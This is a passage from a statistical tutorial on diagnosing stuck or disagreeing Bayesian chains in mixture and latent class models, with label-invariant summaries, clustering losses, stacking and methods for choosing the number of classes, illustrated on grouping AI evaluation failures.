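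A short calculation shows why a single hit is weak evidence. If a random start has a chance $q$ of reaching a particular peak, then $n$ starts all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If one of 200 starts reaches the best value, this suggests that the chance $q$ of a start reaching it is about 0.5%. There is then a 37% chance that all 200 starts would miss a higher peak that is equally hard to reach. If ten starts reach the best value, the chance of missing a higher peak that is equally easy to reach falls to 0.004%. The starts could still miss a higher peak that is much harder to reach.

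Different solutions can share the best likelihood, even when many starts reach it. In the table of 40 prompts, many starts would reach the same maximum through three different groupings. The tester should therefore compare the profiles of the leading solutions as well as their likelihoods, and report any close competitor.

Bayesian chains can separate in the same way, each staying near the peak it reached first. If six of eight chains sort failures by type, this mainly shows that the solution is easy to reach, not that its posterior probability is 75%. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, 2020) proposes weighting the chains by how well they predict held-out data.

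### How a three-class model becomes a two-class model

A tester who fits three classes to the four-check example can reproduce its two real classes in several ways.

| Degenerate solution | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty class | 0.90, ordinary profile | 0.10, failure-prone profile | 0.00, any profile |
| Failure-prone class duplicated | 0.90, ordinary profile | 0.05, failure-prone profile | 0.05, failure-prone profile |
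| Ordinary class duplicated | 0.60, ordinary profile | 0.30, ordinary profile | 0.10, failure-prone profile |

All three rows give every response pattern the same probability. The data contain no information about the profile of an empty class. When two classes are identical, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so weights of 0.05 and 0.05 fit as well as 0.09 and 0.01.

A nearly empty class tends to stay nearly empty in a Markov chain. The sampler draws the class's profile almost entirely from the prior because the class has so few members. Such a profile seldom resembles any real group of units, so the class gains few members and its weight stays near zero. The cycle repeats until a draw happens to fit some of the units.

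A nearly empty class is harder to refill when it has many parameters or a very vague prior. Suppose every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior. A profile drawn from that prior without using the data gives any particular response pattern an average probability of one in 16 with four checks, but about one in a million with 20. The class is therefore much less likely to gain members when there are 20 checks.

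### Stuck chains in a study of children's reading

Xiao, Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2025), in *Bayesian identification and estimation of growth mixture models*, studied this behaviour in reading scores from 405 American children, with up to four scores per child collected every two years from 1986 to 1992. A growth mixture model gives each class its own average curve over time and lets children vary around it. Because the scores are continuous, this is a mixture model but not a latent class model.

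With three classes, maximum likelihood estimation from 1,500 random starts found only one solution, apart from copies with the classes renumbered. But when Xiao and colleagues ran sets of 20 chains in Stan with vague priors, some chains got stuck. In one chain, two of the three class weights were close to zero, and the chain didn't move during the 1,000 draws after warm-up. In another, one weight stayed near zero throughout, and that class's other parameters followed their priors. These chains were most likely caught in degenerate solutions, because the random starts had found no competing grouping.

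The prior on how much children vary within a class was part of the cause. A common choice, the half-Cauchy distribution, occasionally produces enormous values. When a class was nearly empty, there was too little data to rule these out, and the sampler drew values as high as 25,839,500 on a reading scale that ends at 8.4. After draws like that, a chain may be unable to move.

### Four diagnostic steps

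Xiao and colleagues recommend relabelling the draws and then checking them in four steps:

1. Calculate R-hat for every parameter and look for values above 1.10, but continue with the other steps even if there are none.
2. Look for frozen stretches by calculating the standard deviation of the smallest class weight over a moving window of, say, ten draws. If it is exactly zero, the chain isn't moving.
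3. Look for duplicate classes with a distinguishability index.
4. Look for a tiny class by plotting the smallest class weight along with its moving average and moving standard deviation. If a chain alternates between normal and tiny values, k-means clustering can separate the two kinds of stretch.

R-hat alone can be misleading. With one vague prior, only three parameters had an R-hat above 1.10 and the average was 1.05, although some chains had a tiny class throughout. When every chain was frozen, one Stan function returned an R-hat of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000, which are normally signs of success. Another package correctly returned an infinite R-hat.

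The distinguishability index compares two classes, $k$ and $l$, as if they were equally large. Let $f_k(y_i)$ be the probability of unit $i$'s results in class $k$, and let

$$d_i=\frac{f_k(y_i)}{f_k(y_i)+f_l(y_i)}$$

The index for $n$ units is then

$$\text{DI}=100\left\{1+\frac{1}{n\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[d_i\ln d_i+(1-d_i)\ln(1-d_i)\big]\right\}$$

The measure is 0 if both classes explain every unit equally well, and 100 if every unit clearly fits one class better than the other. In the reading study, a value close to 100 was also a sign of a tiny class, because a curve drawn from a vague prior fitted almost none of the children.

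That second use doesn't work for a latent class model with few indicators. In the four-check example, the index is about 58 for the two real classes. An empty class with a 50% failure rate on each check would score about 48 against the ordinary class. A tester looking for a value near 100 would miss it, so it is safer to watch the smallest class weight.

### Results under different priors

Xiao and colleagues simulated scores for 405 children from three known classes to find out which priors cause these problems. They ran 200 chains with each combination of priors. The Dirichlet setting controls how strongly the prior favours equal class weights, and the other prior limits how much children vary within a class. The table shows some of the results.

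| Dirichlet setting | Prior on variation within classes | Groups of four chains with R-hat above 1.10 | Chains frozen throughout | Chains with a tiny class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 84% | 36.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | Half-normal, scale 100 | 92% | 0% | 98.5% |
| 2 | Half-normal, scale 5 | 96% | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | Half-normal, scale 50 | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 6 | Half-normal, scale 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
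| 10 | Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 22% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 10 | Half-normal, scale 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whole chains got stuck only with the half-Cauchy prior, and raising the Dirichlet setting to 10 did not fully prevent this. Tiny classes were rarer when either prior was more informative. All the chains used one simulated dataset, so the percentages would differ for other data.

The third row is puzzling because 96% of the groups of four chains had a high R-hat, but if each chain had a 20% chance of a tiny class, about 59% of the groups would contain one. The index may have failed to detect many tiny classes. In the second row's chains, an index above 95 detected only 52% of the draws in which the smallest weight was below 0.04.

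Stan's warnings were good at detecting frozen chains but no better than chance at detecting tiny classes. Flagging any chain with more than 90 divergent transitions, which are numerical errors in simulating the sampler's path, caught 98% of frozen chains and wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

A class can come out tiny because of the prior rather than a sampling error, even when three classes really exist. A very vague prior spreads a class's parameters over so many implausible values that the posterior may give more probability to solutions that leave the class empty. In that case, running the chains for longer would not bring the class back, but a more realistic prior might.

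Xiao and colleagues found no lasting duplicate classes in either the reading data or this simulation. They produced some on purpose in *Supplementary Material for Bayesian Identification and Estimation of Growth Mixture Models*, by simulating two well-separated classes and fitting three. One chain split the smaller class in two and another split the larger. After the duplicates' weights were added together, both chains nearly matched the correct two-class fit:

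| Fit | Smaller class | Larger class | Average deviance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.22 | 0.78 | 7,141.8 |
| Three classes, smaller one duplicated | 0.24 | 0.76 | 7,145.6 |
| Three classes, larger one duplicated | 0.21 | 0.79 | 7,144.5 |

Renumbering the classes can't turn one of these two chains' splits into the other. Their deviances are nearly identical, which suggests that the chains describe the same two groups.

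### What the remedy costs when failures are rare

A Dirichlet setting of 10 steadies the chains by favouring classes of equal size, which is a questionable assumption when the tester is looking for rare failures. In the real reading data, this setting moved the class weights well away from the maximum-likelihood estimates.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.214 | 0.213 | 0.574 |
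| Bayesian estimate, Dirichlet setting of 10 | 0.267 | 0.286 | 0.447 |
| 95% interval for the Bayesian estimate | 0.154–0.394 | 0.154–0.428 | 0.343–0.555 |

Xiao and colleagues write that the maximum-likelihood estimates fall within the 90% intervals of the Bayesian estimates, but in their supplement the estimate for the largest class, 0.574, lies outside even the 95% interval.

A setting of 10 acts roughly like ten extra children in each class. If everyone's class were known, adding 30 children to 405 would lower the largest weight only from 0.574 to 0.557. The actual drop was about seven times as large, probably partly because many children could belong to more than one class, so even a small influence from the prior also shifts real children between classes. The other priors, and the difference between a posterior average and a peak, may also contribute.

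For a rare failure group, even the direct effect can be large. Suppose the group makes up 1% of the prompts, the model has three classes, and the tester knows every prompt's class.

| Prompts | Members of the group | Estimated weight, setting of 2 | Estimated weight, setting of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

When the classes are unknown, the model may also assign prompts from other classes to the inflated class, which would blur that class's response profile. A tester could then conclude that a severe, rare failure is milder and more common than it is.

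In the simulation, a Dirichlet setting of 6 worked as well as 10 when the prior on variation within classes was tighter, which suggests that realistic priors on the rest of the model reduce the need to favour equal weights. Xiao and colleagues suggest starting with a small setting and raising it only if the diagnostics show problems. They also recommend checking how much the estimates change with the priors. If a rare group doubles in size when the setting changes, the tester should report both figures.

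### Emptying surplus classes on purpose

Some analysts use empty classes deliberately. They fit more classes than they expect to need, with a prior that pushes the weights of surplus classes towards zero, and count the classes that still have members. This model is called an overfitted mixture.

Its theoretical basis is a 2011 result by Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen. Let $\alpha$ be the Dirichlet setting and $d$ the number of parameters in each class. As the data grow, surplus classes become empty if $\alpha<d/2$ and become duplicates if $\alpha>d/2$. The duplicates in the two-class simulation fit this rule, since $\alpha$ was 10 and $d/2$ was 2.5. A latent class model with $J$ yes-or-no checks has $J$ failure probabilities per class, so the threshold would be $J/2$, or 2 for four checks and 10 for 20.

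The rule applies to large samples in which some classes are surplus. In the reading simulation, all three classes were real, but nearly every chain emptied one of them at some point when the setting was 2 and the prior on variation was vague. A prior that removes surplus classes can also remove a real failure group if the group is small or its profile is hard to estimate.

van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, found that even when $\alpha$ is below the threshold, surplus classes may keep a few members and be hard to tell from real ones. Setting $\alpha$ extremely close to zero empties them, but it also leaves the posterior with isolated peaks that an ordinary sampler can't move between.

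Their solution adapts parallel tempering. In the usual version, several chains run at once on increasingly flattened copies of the posterior. Neighbouring chains occasionally swap their current values, so the chain on the true posterior can reach peaks it would not find alone. Unlike separate chains, a tempered chain that swaps often enough also spends time at each peak in proportion to that peak's posterior probability.

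van Havre and colleagues leave the likelihood alone and vary $\alpha$ instead, from 30 down to about one billionth over 25 chains. They draw their conclusions from the chain with the smallest value. Because all the chains share the same likelihood, it cancels out of the rule for accepting a swap. If one chain has setting $a$ and weights $w_k$, and its neighbour has setting $b$ and weights $v_k$, they swap with probability $\min(1,A)$, where

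$$A=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{v_k}{w_k}\right)^{a-b}$$

Suppose the first chain has a setting of 1 and weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the second has a setting of 0.5 and weights of 0.899, 0.100 and 0.001. They swap with a probability of 11%. If the first chain's setting were 5, the probability would be about two in a billion, so the method needs many chains with closely spaced settings.

The published software handles only mixtures of normal distributions for a single variable, so a tester with pass/fail results would have to adapt it. van Havre and colleagues also say that the method counts the classes accurately only when the sample is large enough. A tester can check whether a sample is large enough by simulating results that contain a failure group of the smallest size that matters, and seeing whether the method still finds that group under the prior.

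## Comparing chains with summaries that ignore labels

Relabelling algorithms match two chains as closely as possible, even when the chains have found different groups. An analyst can check whether the chains agree by comparing quantities that don't depend on how the classes are numbered. *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter of Stan's guide, says that only inferences based on such quantities are sound when a model's classes are interchangeable.

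### Quantities that survive renumbering

Five label-invariant summaries are useful for comparing chains:

- The log posterior is the logarithm of the posterior density at a draw. It qualifies only if the prior treats every class alike.
- Predictions for new units are the probabilities that a draw gives to response patterns.
- Sorted class weights list the weights from largest to smallest, whatever the classes' numbers.
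- The number of occupied classes counts the classes that have at least one member in a draw.
- Pairwise co-membership records whether two units share a class.

Analysts should calculate R-hat on these summaries. Differences in how the chains number the classes can't raise it, so a high value means the chains have found different solutions or haven't run long enough.

However, one summary isn't enough to compare chains. For the 40 prompts that each failed twice, a two-class model can find classes based on failure type (falsehoods or privacy leaks) or on severity, and both solutions fit equally well. The table compares a chain at each solution, assuming the two classes are equally large.

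| Summary | Sorted by type | Sorted by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −110.1 | −110.1 |
| Sorted class weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Occupied classes | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted share of prompts with a minor, then a serious falsehood | 7.5% | 5% |
| Predicted share of prompts with a minor falsehood, then a minor leak | 5% | 7.5% |
| Chance that a prompt with two minor falsehoods shares a class with one that has two serious falsehoods | 0.78 | 0.22 |

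The first three rows suggest that the chains agree. Only the predictions and the co-membership reveal that they have found different groups.

Agreement on the parameters can also be misleading. In a regression on 20 data points, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman ran eight chains and got an R-hat below 1.05 for every parameter, yet some chains predicted new data better than others. For this reason, in another example they calculated R-hat on the probability each draw gave each data point.

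R-hat for the number of occupied classes is undefined if every chain always has three, because its denominator is zero. Sorted class weights are safe for comparing chains, but as estimates they exaggerate the difference between classes of similar size, as any ordering constraint does.

### The co-membership matrix

Suppose three draws assign prompts A to E to classes (1,1,2,2,2), (2,2,1,1,1) and (1,1,1,2,2). The co-membership matrix gives, for each pair of prompts, the share of draws in which both are in the same class.

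| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Every prompt has a different group number in draw 2 than in draw 1, but both draws put A with B and C with D and E. The draws match on all ten pairs of prompts, so they are the same grouping. Draw 3 gives four of the five prompts the same number as draw 1 but moves C to the other group, so draws 1 and 3 differ on the four pairs that include C.

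Counting shared class numbers wastes information when the program can calculate membership probabilities. Let $p_{ik}^{(t)}$ be the probability in draw $t$ that unit $i$ belongs to class $k$. Units are independent once the weights and profiles are known, so a formula in Stan's *Inferences supported by mixtures* reduces to

$$P(i\text{ and }j\text{ share a class})\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{ik}^{(t)}\,p_{jk}^{(t)}$$

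where $T$ is the number of draws. In the four-check example, a prompt that fails checks 1 and 2 has a 0.75 chance of being failure-prone, and one that fails checks 1, 2 and 3 has a 0.98 chance. They share a class with probability 0.74. Two different prompts that both fail only checks 1 and 2 share a class with a probability of just 0.62, although their results are identical.

A full matrix for the 13,868 MMLU questions would cover 96 million pairs. But questions with the same response pattern have the same membership probabilities, so with four yes-or-no checks the analyst needs only a 16 by 16 table of patterns.

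### Choosing one representative grouping

Readers usually want a list of groups rather than a matrix. Reporting the most frequent grouping seldom works, because few groupings occur more than once among the samples. Wade and Ghahramani (2019), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, drew 10,000 samples for the dataset of 82 galaxy speeds and got 9,636 different groupings. They recommend choosing the grouping with the smallest average distance from the samples, which requires a measure of distance between groupings.

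Binder's loss counts the pairs of units on which two groupings disagree. If $c_i$ is unit $i$'s class in one grouping and $\hat c_i$ its class in the other, then

$$B(c,\hat c)=\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathbf 1(c_i=c_j)-\mathbf 1(\hat c_i=\hat c_j)\big|$$

where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average loss depends on the draws only through the co-membership matrix. The Rand index, the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, contains the same information.

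Variation of information measures how much each grouping leaves unknown about the other. Let $n_{kl}$ be the number of units in group $k$ of one grouping and group $l$ of the other, let $n_{k+}$ and $n_{+l}$ be the sizes of those groups, and let $n$ be the total. Then

$$VI(c,\hat c)=\sum_k\frac{n_{k+}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{k+}}{n}+\sum_l\frac{n_{+l}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{+l}}{n}-2\sum_{k,l}\frac{n_{kl}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{kl}}{n}$$

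The distance is in bits. It is 0 for identical groupings and at most $\log_2 n$. Draws 1 and 3 above are 1.10 bits apart. The table gives the average distance from each of four candidate groupings to the three draws.

| Candidate | Average Binder's loss | Average variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| AB, CDE | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| AB, C, DE | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| ABC, DE | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| ABCDE | 6.00 | 0.97 |

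Both measures favour the grouping in draws 1 and 2. Five prompts have 52 possible groupings, so a program could try them all, but 20 prompts have about 52 trillion. Wade and Ghahramani's program starts from one grouping and repeatedly merges or splits groups while the average distance falls. It can stop at a local minimum, so they recommend running it from several starting points. The best grouping it finds is often one the chain never visited.

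### Why the two measures give different groups

Minimizing Binder's loss tends to split groups. Suppose 1,000 prompts really form two groups of 500. Putting them all in one group gets 250,000 pairs wrong, while putting each prompt in its own group gets 249,500 wrong, so the 1,000 groups of one are slightly closer to the truth by Binder's loss. The single group is much closer by variation of information, at 1 bit from the truth compared with about 9 bits for the groups of one.

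The same tendency affects prompts on the border between groups. Such a prompt may have a co-membership below 0.5 with every other prompt, and Binder's loss then favours putting it in a group of its own. Wade and Ghahramani simulated points from four overlapping normal distributions and fitted a mixture model with no fixed number of components. The measures work in the same way there, although the model isn't a latent class model because the data are continuous.

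| Points | Groups, Binder's loss | Groups, variation of information | Points misclassified, Binder's loss | Points misclassified, variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 400 | 17 | 4 | 31 | 18 |
| 800 | 24 | 4 | 62 | 47 |
| 1,600 | 41 | 4 | 93 | 49 |

With more data, more points fell on the borders between groups, and Binder's loss split them into more small groups. A tester using Binder's loss could report dozens of tiny failure groups made up of prompts whose group is uncertain.

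Variation of information can make the opposite mistake and merge groups that are distinct. Balocchi and Wade (2025), in *Beyond point estimation*, simulated data from two heavily overlapping normal distributions. Binder's loss produced 59 groups, but variation of information put all the data into one. Rare failure groups are especially easy to lose because merging a group that holds 1% of the prompts into the rest adds a loss of only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a group that holds half of them. A tester looking for rare failures should check the co-membership matrix for small blocks of high values before accepting a grouping that leaves them out.

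### Credible balls

A representative grouping doesn't show how much the draws vary around it. Wade and Ghahramani propose a credible ball, which resembles a 95% interval for a number. It contains every grouping within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the representative grouping $c^*$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value that covers at least 95% of the posterior:

$$\{c: d(c^*,c)\le\varepsilon\}$$

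In the five-prompt example, a ball of radius 0 around the grouping AB, CDE covers two of the three draws. To cover at least 95% of the draws, the ball must also include the grouping in draw 3, which requires a radius of 1.10 bits.

A ball may contain thousands of groupings, so the analyst describes it by its extremes: the most distant grouping overall, the most distant of those with the fewest groups, and the most distant of those with the most groups. For the galaxy speeds, variation of information gave a representative grouping with three groups and a ball with a radius of 1.83 bits. The groupings in the ball had two to 15 groups, and the most distant had eight. A tester who reported only the three groups would greatly overstate how certain the result is.

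Wade and Ghahramani argue that a heat map of the co-membership matrix makes the groups look more certain than the credible ball does. Monni, in *Invited comment on Article by Wade and Ghahramani*, doubts that a few examples show that this holds in general. He also notes that many groupings may tie for each extreme of the ball, so describing them can be as hard as describing the whole ball. Wade and Ghahramani reply that they consider only groupings that the chain has visited, and that in their experience this leaves at most a handful.

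In the same published discussion, Friel and Rastelli point out that if the posterior has several separate modes, a ball large enough to cover them will also cover irrelevant groupings between them. This problem matters more for chains that disagree. Friel and Rastelli suggest listing every grouping whose posterior probability exceeds a threshold. Wade and Ghahramani answer that when no grouping occurs twice in the draws, such a list would contain either every sampled grouping or none.

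Other discussants asked whether a 95% ball contains the true grouping 95% of the time. Wade and Ghahramani simulated 50 datasets and found that the balls contained it more often than their stated probabilities, so the balls were wider than necessary. However, the model suited the simulated data, and the result may not hold for a misspecified model.

Paulon, Trippa and Müller argue that the choice of loss should depend on the purpose of the analysis. They grouped ten types of sarcoma by how many patients responded to treatment, with between two and 29 patients per type. These data have the same form as failure counts over repeated runs. Using variation of information as the loss put each type in its own group, although the estimated response rates hardly differed. A loss that rewards groups with clearly different rates put nine types together and left only Ewing's sarcoma separate. They also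 note that an investigator who cares about one group, such as the patients who benefit most, can report the uncertainty about that group alone. A tester investigating one dangerous failure group could do the same.

These tools also work when the model has more classes than it needs. Frühwirth-Schnatter, Grün and Malsiner-Walli fitted ten classes to Wade and Ghahramani's 200 simulated points, using a prior that empties unneeded classes. After warm-up, the number of occupied classes alternated between four and five. They didn't have to relabel anything to get the representative grouping, which had four groups and misplaced six points.

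### When the average matches no solution

A representative grouping can be one that no chain supports. Suppose 40 prompts divide evenly into minor falsehoods, serious falsehoods, minor leaks and serious leaks. A third of the draws split them by type, a third split them by severity, and a third put minor falsehoods with serious leaks and serious falsehoods with minor leaks. Two prompts in the same category then share a class in every draw, and two prompts in different categories share a class in a third of the draws.

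| Reported grouping | Average Binder's loss | Average variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three solutions | 267 | 1.33 |
| Four groups, one per category | 200 | 1.00 |
| One group | 400 | 1.00 |

Every draw has two groups, but the summary that minimizes Binder's loss has four. Under variation of information, four groups and one group score equally well, and both score better than every solution the chains found. If the draws had contained only the sorting by type and the sorting by severity, in equal numbers, the four groups would tie with those two sortings on both measures.

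Balocchi and Wade found a case like this in simulated data with four overlapping components, one in each quadrant of a plane. Some draws merged the two components on the left, and others merged the two at the top. The best single grouping by variation of information merged three components and didn't match any of the posterior's main solutions.

They propose reporting a few weighted groupings instead. Their algorithm works like k-means but clusters draws rather than data points. It assigns each draw to the nearest representative grouping, replaces each representative with the best grouping for the draws assigned to it, and repeats. The analyst adds representatives until another one would reduce the average distance only slightly. In the four-component example, three representatives were enough.

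Balocchi and Wade also report the "meet" of the representatives, which keeps two units together only if every representative does. In their example, it had four large groups that matched the true components and five small groups of points whose placement varied. For the 40 prompts, the meet is the four categories. It shows which prompts always stay together, but a tester shouldn't present it as a solution that the model found.

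Some clustering methods, such as HDBSCAN, leave units out, and ordinary distances don't account for this. If one grouping leaves out only the first of four prompts and another leaves out only the other three, these distances treat the groupings as identical, because each separates the first prompt from the rest. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (Li and Wade, 2026) adds a penalty for every unit that one grouping includes and the other leaves out. A tester could use this measure to compare repeated runs of HDBSCAN, which isn't a mixture model.

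The weight of a representative grouping is its share of the draws. If the chains never move between solutions, that share isn't a posterior probability.

Analysts should therefore compare chains before pooling them. In the two chains that sorted the 40 prompts by type and by severity, the probability that two particular prompts shared a class was 0.78 and 0.22, respectively. Pooling the chains gives 0.50, the same value analysts would see if a single solution left the pair completely uncertain. More indicators might resolve that uncertainty, but if the chains disagree, analysts have two rival explanations to investigate.

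### Stacking chains that don't mix

Sometimes a tester needs a single prediction, such as the failure rate on new prompts, even though the chains disagree. Giving every chain equal weight makes the answer depend on the starting points. Yao and colleagues propose stacking, which weights the chains by how well their combined predictions fit data left out of the fit. It chooses weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$ for $M$ chains that are at least zero, add up to 1 and maximise

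$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,p_m(y_i\mid y_{-i})$$

Here $p_m(y_i\mid y_{-i})$ is the probability that chain $m$ gives to unit $i$'s results when the model is fitted without them. The method estimates this by reweighting the existing draws, giving less weight to those that fit unit $i$ especially well. This avoids refitting the model once per unit, which would be slow and could send a chain to a different solution. The loo package in R does this reweighting for models fitted in Stan.

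If 19 chains find one solution and one chain finds another, stacking doesn't give the 19 more weight just because there are more of them. It gives almost no weight to a chain that predicts badly. In one regression example, it dropped a chain that spent 8,000 iterations at a solution that fit the noise in the data.

The example closest to a latent class model is a topic model of *Pride and Prejudice*, which treats each paragraph as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Yao and colleagues held back 30% of the words for testing and ran 30 chains, which settled on different solutions. Stacking raised the average log probability of a test word by about 0.2 over the best single chain, which makes each word about 22% more probable on average. In a model with five topics, no chain received a weight above 0.20, so keeping only the best chain would have discarded much of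 the useful information.

Stacking helps only if the chains differ. In a small neural network with widely scattered starting values, stacking predicted better than the best of 50 chains. When the starting values were all close to zero, the 50 chains were practically identical, so stacking had no benefit. Starting near zero was also the most efficient option in that example, but good starting values are hard to know in advance.

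Stacking doesn't give the Bayesian posterior, even with unlimited data. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 values from two equally common groups, centred on 10 and −10, and fitted a model that allowed only one centre. The posterior put almost all its probability on the positive side, because that side fitted this sample slightly better. Stacking gave the positive side a weight of 0.52 and described the data much better, but only by combining two solutions that are alternatives under the model.

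The same is true of the original table of 40 prompts with two failures each, where averaging the predictions of the three best solutions makes the results 58% more probable than any one of them does. If the tester collected more prompts and one solution fitted slightly better than the others, the posterior would eventually concentrate on that solution, while stacking would still give each about a third of the weight. A stacking weight of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that a grouping has a 33% chance of being right. When a blend predicts much better than any single solution, the model is probably misspecified, perhaps because it has too few classes.

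### A procedure for evaluation data

The following procedure adapts the steps that Yao and colleagues recommend to a search for failure groups:

1. Set aside some prompts for testing. Fit the model to the rest with many chains, say 20, starting each from a different random assignment of prompts to classes.
2. Check each chain separately. Split it in half and calculate R-hat between the halves for the label-invariant summaries. Look for frozen stretches and tiny classes, and set aside the chains that have them, but keep a record of how many there were.
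3. Calculate R-hat across the remaining chains for the log posterior, the sorted weights, the predicted probabilities of common response patterns, and the co-membership of a few hundred pairs. Choose the pairs before looking at the results, and include some prompts that fail often.
4. Measure the variation of information between draws from different chains and between draws from the same chain. If the first distance is typically no larger than the second and every R-hat is below 1.01, pool the chains.
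5. If the chains disagree, sort them into sets that agree. For each set, report a representative grouping, the response profiles, the log posterior and the accuracy of its predictions for the test prompts.
6. Run more chains. If they reveal a new solution with a similar log posterior or similar predictions, add it to the report and run more.
7. For each failure group, report whether it recurs in the other solutions and under other reasonable priors.
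8. Use stacking only if the tester needs a combined prediction, and don't present its weights as the probabilities of the groupings.

If the chains reach two solutions, the tester can carry out step 7 by taking the members of a group in one solution and finding the class in the other that overlaps most with them. The overlap is the number of prompts in both divided by the number in at least one.

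| Group in the first solution | Prompts | Best match in the second solution | Prompts in both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data revealed in translations | 60 | 58 prompts | 57 | 0.93 |
| Warnings missing from medical answers | 110 | 130 prompts | 70 | 0.41 |

The tester could report that the privacy group recurs across chains, even though the chains group the other prompts differently. The group of missing warnings depends on which solution a chain reached, so the report should describe both versions.

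Current practice is far from this procedure, as two of the benchmark studies show. FailureScope checked stability with a label-invariant measure, the adjusted Rand index, but its clustering method has no posterior to explore. The DINA analysis of mathematics problems fit a latent class model but reported only a single estimate. Anyone rerunning that analysis could compare the results by checking which problems require the same skills as one another in each run, without matching the skill numbers.

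## How many classes there are and whether they are real

The program always fits as many classes as the analyst requests, so chains can agree perfectly on classes that don't correspond to anything real. The analyst has to choose the number of classes, then find out whether they are distinct kinds of unit or slices of a continuous scale.

### The Bayesian information criterion

Adding a class never lowers the highest likelihood a latent class model can reach, so likelihood alone can't determine the number of classes. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for each parameter:

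$$\text{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log n$$

Here $L$ is the maximised likelihood, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of units. The analyst fits models with one class, two classes and so on, and keeps the one with the lowest BIC.

If the results of 1,000 prompts match the four-check example exactly, with 10% of the prompts in the failure-prone class, going from one class to two raises the log-likelihood by about 76, which lowers BIC by 151. The five extra parameters raise BIC by 5 log 1,000, or 34.5, so it clearly favors two classes. A third class would raise BIC by another 34.5 without improving the fit, which is already perfect. With only 100 prompts, the better fit of two classes lowers BIC by 15.1, but the extra parameters raise it by 23.0. BIC then selects one class, although the failure-prone class is real and has ten members.

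The derivation of BIC assumes that the likelihood has a single rounded peak. A surplus class breaks that assumption, because an empty class can have any profile without changing the likelihood. In *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of methods for finding test questions that work differently in different groups, Wallin and Huang (2026) advise care with criteria such as BIC when classes are weakly identified. They add that a better score for more classes doesn't establish what the additional classes mean.

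### The bootstrap likelihood ratio test

A significance test for an extra class uses the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from $K$ classes to $K+1$. Analysts normally compare such a statistic with a chi-square distribution, but that comparison is generally invalid here. If the extra class doesn't exist, its weight is zero, at the edge of the possible values, and its profile is undefined. The bootstrap test replaces the chi-square distribution with simulation:

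1. Fit both models to the real data and calculate the statistic.
2. Simulate a dataset of the same size from the fitted model with $K$ classes.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999. If $b$ simulated statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/1{,}000$.

The simulated datasets need as many random starts as the real one. If the program often misses the best solution with $K+1$ classes in the simulated data, the simulated statistics will be too small, and the real statistic will look too large by comparison.

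A small p-value is evidence against a model with $K$ classes whose indicators are independent within each class. There may be more than $K$ classes, but indicators that depend on each other within a class would also produce a small p-value.

### Priors on the number of classes

A Bayesian analyst can treat the number of classes, $K$, as another unknown. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) studies a model that draws $K$ from a prior, then draws the $K$ class weights from a Dirichlet distribution. The posterior probability of each $K$ is proportional to its prior probability times the average probability of the data over all weights and profiles with $K$ classes. This averaging penalises unnecessary classes, and BIC approximates it.

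The more common alternative is the Dirichlet process mixture, which has infinitely many components, of which any sample occupies only some. With concentration parameter $\alpha$, the expected number of occupied components among $n$ units is, before seeing any data,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the expected number of occupied components under a Dirichlet process prior is 5.2 for 100 units, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000. In simulated data with three normal components, Miller and Harrison found that the Dirichlet process mixture added tiny extra clusters, while the posterior from a model with a prior on the number of components, $K$, concentrated on three.

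However, the Dirichlet prior on the class weights again gives rare failure groups a low probability. With two classes and a Dirichlet parameter of 1, the prior probability that either class holds 1% of the units or less is only 2%. Miller and Harrison also warn that an estimated number of components is meaningful only to the extent that the model describes each component correctly.

### A theorem about slightly wrong models

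Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, prove what happens when that description is wrong. Suppose the model builds mixtures from a family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, but the data come from a distribution $f_0$ that no finite mixture of that family matches exactly. The theorem has four conditions:

- The prior gives positive probability to mixtures arbitrarily close to $f_0$, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.
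- Similar parameters give similar component distributions.
- Each finite mixture has only one set of weights and components, apart from their numbering.
- If a component's parameters move off towards infinity or the edge of their range, its distribution becomes either endlessly flat or endlessly concentrated.

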